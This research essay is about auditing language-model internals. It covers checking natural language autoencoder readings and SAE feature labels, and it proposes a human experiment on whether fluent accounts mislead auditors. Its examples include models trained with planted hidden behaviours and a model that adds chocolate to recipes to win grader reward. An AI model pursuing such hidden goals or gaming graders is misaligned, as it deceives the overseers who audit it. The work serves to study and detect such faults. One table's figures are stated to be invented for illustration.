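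Researchers prefer to check an explanation by changing the model's internal state and seeing whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. When Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a "Texas" feature became active before the answer "Austin". Researchers replaced it with a "California" feature, and the model answered "Sacramento". According to *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026), a tool called Circuit Tracer lets users make such edits. These edits are probably the best check available to an auditor, but each case takes a lot of work to prepare.

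### Three experts and 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a display that brings people back into the automated labelling of SAE features. Three language models separately write a label for each feature, and one of the three also scores all the labels. The user sees passages that activate the feature, the points on which the labels agree, and the scores.

The user first compares similar features to see whether they divide one concept arbitrarily. In one case, a feature was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each label looked right by itself, but an auditor who relied on the first feature to find every such word would miss "state". The user then judges whether the labels fit the passages. Finally, if they don't fit, she decides whether the labels missed a pattern in spelling or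 context, or whether the feature has no clear pattern.

Judging every label this way would take more than 200 hours at the experts' pace, so DECODE collects a small number of judgements and trains a classifier on them to predict the rest. The collected judgements cover typical features first, then those that are hardest for the classifier.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours on 16,384 features from Google's Gemma-2-9B. To score the researchers, one of DECODE's authors labelled the 233 features that at least one of them had fully judged. The scores therefore measure agreement with that author, who relied partly on an AI's reasons. They are given as macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. F1 combines precision (the share of labels in a category that were right) with recall (the share of the category's true members that were found). Macro-F1 is the average F1 across the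 five categories, each weighted equally however rare it is.

| Source of the judgements | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert plus the classifier | 0.37–0.41 |
| Only the features that expert judged by hand | 0.60–0.65 |
| Only the features the classifier judged | 0.23–0.29 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Experts using the classifier did barely better overall than the automatic scores, but the two methods made different mistakes. The automatic scores correctly identified only 10% of the features with no clear pattern and rated 58% of them as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87%. An auditor would much prefer the experts' results, because she could waste days on a meaningless feature with a convincing label.

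Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgements, but the combined score was no better than each expert's score by hand. Most of the gain came from replacing the classifier's guesses with another expert's direct judgement, which corrected a net 158 labels, compared with a net 9 for majority votes. The features were also unusually hard for the classifier, because DECODE had picked many of them for being ambiguous.

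Seeing the description that the labels shared sometimes misled one expert, who usually read it before the passages. For a feature described as "missing", this expert looked for that idea in the passages, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way. The other two experts looked at the passages first and did not have this problem. Kim and colleagues therefore suggest showing the evidence before the labels. Three reversals by one person are weak support for this change, but it would take little effort.

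The evaluation had no group using a simpler display, so it can't show how much DECODE helped. One expert who had previously used spreadsheets for this work thought DECODE would have been much more convenient. Another wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature responded, which would let an auditor test a label on text the labelling models hadn't processed.

### One reading, claim by claim

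The NLA reading that anticipated the "rabbit" rhyme shows how these ideas could work together. The prompt was "A rhyming couplet: He saw a carrot and had to grab it," followed by a line break. In a shortened paraphrase, the reading went:

*A playful verse with a joke at the end. It has the header "Foolish poetry!", and someone has asked, "Can you fix this poem?" The last word is "rabbit". The next line will probably reveal a rabbit.*

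The table splits this into five claims. The comparisons with the prompt are real, but the recurrence and deletion figures are invented.

| Claim | Comparison with the prompt | Earlier readings that repeat it | Rise in error without it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The text is playful verse | Fits the words "rhyming couplet" | 8 of 9 | 4% | Accept |
| It has the header "Foolish poetry!" | No such header | 1 of 9 | 1% | Drop |
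| Someone asked for help with the poem | No such request | 0 of 9 | 0% | Drop |
| The last word is "rabbit" | The last word is "it" | 0 of 9 | 7% | Drop, but keep "rabbit" as a lead |
| The next line will reveal a rabbit | The prompt can't settle this | 1 of 9 | 3% | Test |

An auditor could check the first four claims against the prompt in under a minute. The signs would be a poor substitute for this check. The claim with the largest rise in error is false, perhaps because the word "rabbit" helps the reconstructor even in a false sentence. The claim about the next line hardly recurs, which would make sense if the model planned only at the line break.

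To test that claim, the auditor could first let the model continue. Here the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", as the NLA had predicted. But the NLA might have inferred the rhyme from the mention of a carrot. To check this, the auditor could give the prompt alone to another model and ask for the last word of the next line. If that model also gave "rabbit", the correct prediction would be little evidence that the original model had planned the rhyme.

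The auditor would then need to change the activation, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did when they swapped the rabbit for a mouse. This worked about half the time, but they acknowledge that pushing the activation might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since it was in the edited text. When they replaced the whole activation instead, Opus 4.6 didn't change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where researchers had already located the plan.

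An auditor could reasonably write that the activation at the line break contained information about a rabbit and that changing the activation could alter the rhyme. She should be less sure that Opus 4.6 had settled on "rabbit". She should leave the header and the request for help out of her report.

### Overtrust, time and lost leads

A reliability score can itself mislead people. In an experiment on AI medical answers, shading the uncertain words made people agree with the AI more. An auditor might likewise treat a claim without a warning as verified. By contrast, two of DECODE's three experts mostly ignored the scores, and the third consulted them but never changed a judgement because of them. These experts knew how unreliable such scores are, but a less experienced auditor might not. Scores can also be manipulated, since Dingeto was able to choose false words that barely affected an NLA's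 reconstruction. Showing what was measured, such as "in 8 of 9 earlier readings", would be safer than showing a green tick or "89% reliable".

Checking also takes time. DECODE's experts needed roughly 50 seconds to judge whether a feature's labels fit. At that pace, an auditor with 100 readings of ten claims each would need about 14 hours, before running any experiments. Generating the readings also takes a lot of computation. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to run an NLA on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Auditors will have to skip most claims, so a display should help them find the few that could change the verdict, such as a claim about a hidden goal, which deserves a test even if its score is low.

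A false claim can contain a useful clue, so hiding everything that looks unreliable can remove information that would help auditors. Lek and colleagues' tests showed that a reading can be mostly wrong and still identify its text. Denamganaï similarly points out that a few true claims can be enough to pick the right description from several rivals. A filter that removed every false statement from the poem reading would have deleted "The last word is 'rabbit'", which contained the word the model was about to write.

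A display could instead grey out claims that failed a check and keep the full reading one click away. Auditors could then search the grey text for leads without copying it into a verdict. This design is also untested, and greyed-out claims might still influence auditors who see them several times.

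## How could one test whether a display misleads auditors?

No published experiment seems to have given human auditors accounts of a model's internals that contained known errors and counted how many they caught. In the closest experiment, Harmanpreet Kaur's team altered some of the output they showed data scientists so that the explanations made no sense. According to MIT Technology Review, the tools still made participants more willing to deploy a model, even when they felt something was wrong. But those explanations were charts, not written accounts of a model's internals. In *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), users explored real features freely for 30 minutes, so there were no right answers to score.

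Researchers rarely test AI explanations of any kind on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 mentioned a test with people in the title or abstract, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported one, some with just two or three experts. The true share is probably higher, because the search covered phrases such as "human evaluation" but not "user study", a common name for such tests. Suh and colleagues also cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users, still a low share.

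An experiment on auditors is feasible, though, and most of its parts already exist.

### A fault that is really there

To score the auditors' verdicts, researchers need a model with a known fault, so they would train a fault into one. They should then check that the training worked. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes such a check on 13 AuditBench models. To pass, a model had to show its hidden behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it. It also had to show the behaviour more often than the ordinary model Qwen3-14B, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference entirely above 20 percentage points. Only seven models passed, so an auditor who found nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been right.

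About half the models in the experiment should have no planted fault. Otherwise, an auditor who condemned every model would get a perfect score.

### True and false accounts

Most readings by natural language autoencoders (NLAs) contain at least one false claim, so researchers would have few wholly true readings to use in a test. They would have to cut the readings down to one or two claims and label each claim true or false.

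Claims about the text a model was reading are the easiest to label. Denamganaï had a model write 400 accounts from the text itself, then had an AI judge reject the 66 that it found didn't fit. The judge was a small model relying on its own reading of the text, so people should check the labels too.

To label claims about causes as true or false, researchers could use the prompt edits of Karvonen and colleagues, who measured whether editing a detail of the prompt changed the model's behaviour. If the edit made little difference, the claim that the detail caused the behaviour is false. It is still plausible, because an AI investigator thought the hypothesis worth testing. Claims about a model's beliefs can't be labelled this way, so the experiment would have to leave out some of the claims auditors care about most.

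True and false accounts should match in length and style. For the model that put chocolate in recipes, a matched pair might be "The model is adding an ingredient that it thinks graders reward" and "The model is adding an ingredient that it thinks children enjoy". Researchers could test the match by asking an AI judge to pick out the false accounts without seeing any evidence. If the judge succeeded, something in the wording would be revealing which accounts were false.

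Each claim needs a terse version and a fluent one. The fluent version mustn't add claims, since every extra claim is another chance of error. If it is longer, the experiment can't separate the effect of fluency from that of length. Comparing fluent prose with clumsy prose of the same length would solve this.

### Four groups

Researchers would assign auditors at random to four groups.

| Group | Accounts of internals |
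|---|---|
| No accounts | None |
| Terse | True and false claims in a few plain words |
| Fluent | The same claims in polished prose |
| Unrelated | Polished accounts of activations from other texts |

Every group would have the same amount of time and could question the model without limit. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues) warns that a tool for reading internals can seem useful when the gain comes from better questioning. The experiment would have this flaw if the group without accounts couldn't question the model.

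The comparison between terse and fluent accounts shows what the display does. The unrelated accounts show how much of any effect comes from simply having something convincing to read:

fluent − none = (unrelated − none) + (fluent − unrelated)

Each word stands for a group's average result, such as its confidence or its share of correct verdicts. The first bracket is the effect of polished prose unrelated to the activation. The second is the effect of the content of the real accounts. If auditors became equally confident with real and unrelated accounts, the information in the accounts wouldn't explain their confidence.

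Lukassen and colleagues used this control with AI judges. They shuffled the explanations of 60 energy forecasts so that each forecast was paired with an explanation of a different one.

| Explanation | Judgments that were right | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Of this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Of another forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The rise in confidence with mismatched explanations narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051), so it is only weak evidence that empty text affects confidence.

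Researchers have also used controls like this with people. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) compared people who saw explanations of an image classifier with people who saw none and people who saw uninformative heat maps. It called the last group "critical". In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), people guessed ages from photographs with a model's help, and even obviously unreliable heat maps did not lower their trust in the model.

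If the unrelated accounts come from the faulty model, they may mention its hidden behaviour and help the auditor. Accounts from an ordinary version of the model would avoid this. An account of a cooking text would also be too easy to reject beside a conversation about tax law. Lek and colleagues instead paired texts that differ in one important respect, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", and swapped their explanations. They used AI readers, but the same swap would make a hard test for people.

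Even well-chosen unrelated accounts don't isolate persuasion perfectly, because auditors can lose time checking false leads in these accounts whether or not they believe them.

### What to record

For each account, auditors should say whether they accept or flag it and how likely they think it is to be false. Researchers would then report separate flagging rates for true and false accounts. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw a heat map with a model's identification of a bird believed 72.4% of the correct identifications and 67.2% of the incorrect ones, so they barely distinguished the two (d′ of about 0.15).

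Stated probabilities show whether auditors are sure of their mistakes. To encourage honest answers, researchers could pay according to a penalty:

penalty = (stated chance that the account is false − truth)²

where truth is 1 for a false account and 0 for a true one. An auditor who believes that an account is 70% likely to be false expects the smallest penalty if she says 70%.

Larger payments won't necessarily make people more careful. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) had 52 people diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. People promised a larger bonus and told the disease was deadly took longer over each decision but accepted more of an AI's wrong advice. But in the maze experiments, people accepted less wrong advice when they could earn more. Since the effect of stakes is uncertain, they should be the same for all four groups.

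Auditors' ratings of their trust in the display would be simpler to collect, but they could be misleading. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared two kinds of explanation for a simulated AI that judged whether meals were high in fat. One showed similar meals, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognized. People who only had to predict the AI's decision preferred the explanation with similar meals and trusted it more. Others, who had to judge the meals themselves with the AI's advice, preferred and trusted the ingredient lists, even though they recognized the AI's errors better with the similar meals. So ratings from the prediction task did not show which explanation people would prefer when they made the judgement themselves, and their ratings in that second task did not show which one helped them catch errors.

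Buçinca and colleagues suspect that prediction tasks mislead because they force people to study the explanations, which people may skip when they have a decision to make. The experiment on auditors has a similar problem. Someone who has to accept or flag every account will read it more suspiciously than an auditor who is looking for a hidden goal and only glances at the accounts. Flagging rates alone would probably make a display look safer than it is.

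Auditors should give a verdict on the model as well as judging single accounts, and researchers should count the false claims in the auditors' written reasons. If auditors give a first verdict before they see any accounts, researchers can count how often auditors change a wrong verdict to a right one after reading them, and how often they do the reverse. This two-step method works better for verdicts on a model than for judgments of single accounts, because auditors can form a first opinion of a model by talking to it.

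### Is the display at fault, or the accounts?

If the accounts barely improve auditors' verdicts, the display may be hiding useful information, or the accounts may contain too little. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) offers a way to tell which, by comparing people with an ideal reader who has the same information, knows how often each piece of evidence goes with each answer, and always makes the best decision.

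In an invented example, half the models have a hidden fault, so guessing is right 50% of the time. Auditors are right 60% of the time without accounts and 65% with them. If the ideal reader would be right 80% of the time, auditors have gained 5 of the 20 percentage points available, and a better display might help them gain more. If the ideal reader would be right only 66% of the time, the display is about as good as it can be, and the accounts need improving.

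The ideal reader's score is hard to estimate for prose because almost every account is unique. A naive calculation can match each account to the right answer and make the ideal reader look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar pieces of evidence and testing the groups on data they set aside.

### How many auditors?

Suppose auditors flag 70% of false accounts in the terse display and researchers want to detect a fall to 50% in the fluent one. They want an 80% chance of finding a fall of this size, and a 5% chance of a false positive if there is no difference. The number of independent judgments per display is

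n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.7, p₂ is 0.5 and p̄ is their average, 0.6. This gives about 93.

Judgments by the same auditor aren't independent, because some auditors flag more than others. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation that comes from such differences between people. If each auditor judges m false accounts, researchers need to multiply n by

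1 + (m − 1) × ICC

If each auditor judges ten false accounts and the ICC is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. The number of judgments needed per display then rises from 93 to 177, which takes 18 auditors. Giving each auditor twenty false accounts would only reduce the number of auditors to 14, because each extra judgment by the same person adds less information.

The answer changes a good deal with different aims and assumptions. The values in the table are based on an ICC of 0.1 and ten false accounts per auditor and display, except where noted.

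| What researchers want to detect | Auditors needed |
|---|---|
| Flagged errors fall from 70% to 50% | 18 per display |
| The same, with an ICC of 0.3 | 35 per display |
| The same, with every auditor using both displays | 9 in total |
| d′ falls from 1.05 to 0.51 | About 34 per display |
| Right verdicts fall from 70% to 50%, one model each | 93 per group |
| The same, five models each | 27 per group |

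The fourth row matters because auditors who flag fewer errors may have become worse at spotting false accounts, or may just be less willing to object. Distinguishing between the two requires nearly twice as many auditors, each of whom must also judge ten true accounts.

The test needs the fewest auditors if each one uses both displays, with half starting on each. But the figure of nine assumes that fluent prose affects everyone equally. If it sways some auditors much more than others, the average from nine people could be misleading. Auditors who become suspicious of the first display may also stay suspicious when they switch to the second.

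None of these figures allows for differences between accounts. If every auditor read the same ten false accounts, the result might depend on those ten. Researchers should draw each auditor's accounts from a larger pool and allow for variation between accounts when they analyze the results, as Johnson did with the pictures.

### Who could take part?

With 18 auditors in each of the four groups, the test would have 72, far more than any comparable study has had. Anthropic's auditing game had four teams, the sabotage experiment had one auditor, and the DECODE evaluation had three experts. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight experts who used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to debug an image model. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments on relying on AI, and 20 of them used novices.

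Specialists are hard to recruit because taking part keeps them from their normal work, as it did for the fraud analysts in a study AIhub describes. None of the three popular explanation methods in that study improved the analysts' decisions. Kaur's later experiment with 119 machine-learning practitioners suggests that researchers can get a large sample if they accept people who know how models work but don't audit them for a living. Such people could compare the displays, and a few real auditors could repeat part of the experiment to see whether the results hold for them.

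Lay people can do some of the preliminary work, such as checking whether a label fits the inputs that activate a neuron. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) cut the cost of this check about thirtyfold for image models by choosing the most informative images to show people.

AI models can help with similar work. In *C²R* (2026), three people and GPT-5-mini used feature labels to predict which texts would activate a feature, and the model agreed with the people 97.3% of the time. This figure may overstate the model's reliability, because if most texts don't activate the feature, answering "no" every time would also produce high agreement. Label scores based on the people's predictions and those based on the model's had a correlation of only 0.74.

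Using AI models in place of the auditors themselves is riskier. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of language models' results with those of 156 published experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulated experiment could therefore easily find that fluent prose misleads auditors when it doesn't. Lukassen and colleagues, whose judges were all AI models, call tests with people the necessary next step.

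Hullman's team thinks simulated participants are useful for finding problems in a design before real people take part. They also describe a way to combine the two kinds of data. In its simplest form,

estimate = AI average on all accounts + average of (human − AI) on the accounts both judged

If AI models flagged 60% of 1,000 false accounts, and human auditors flagged 10 percentage points fewer than the models did on the 100 accounts both judged, the estimate for humans would be 50%. The human judgments correct the AI's average error if those 100 accounts are a random sample. But the estimate is much more precise than one based on the human data alone only if the AI and the auditors tend to flag the same accounts, and checking this requires judgments from human auditors.
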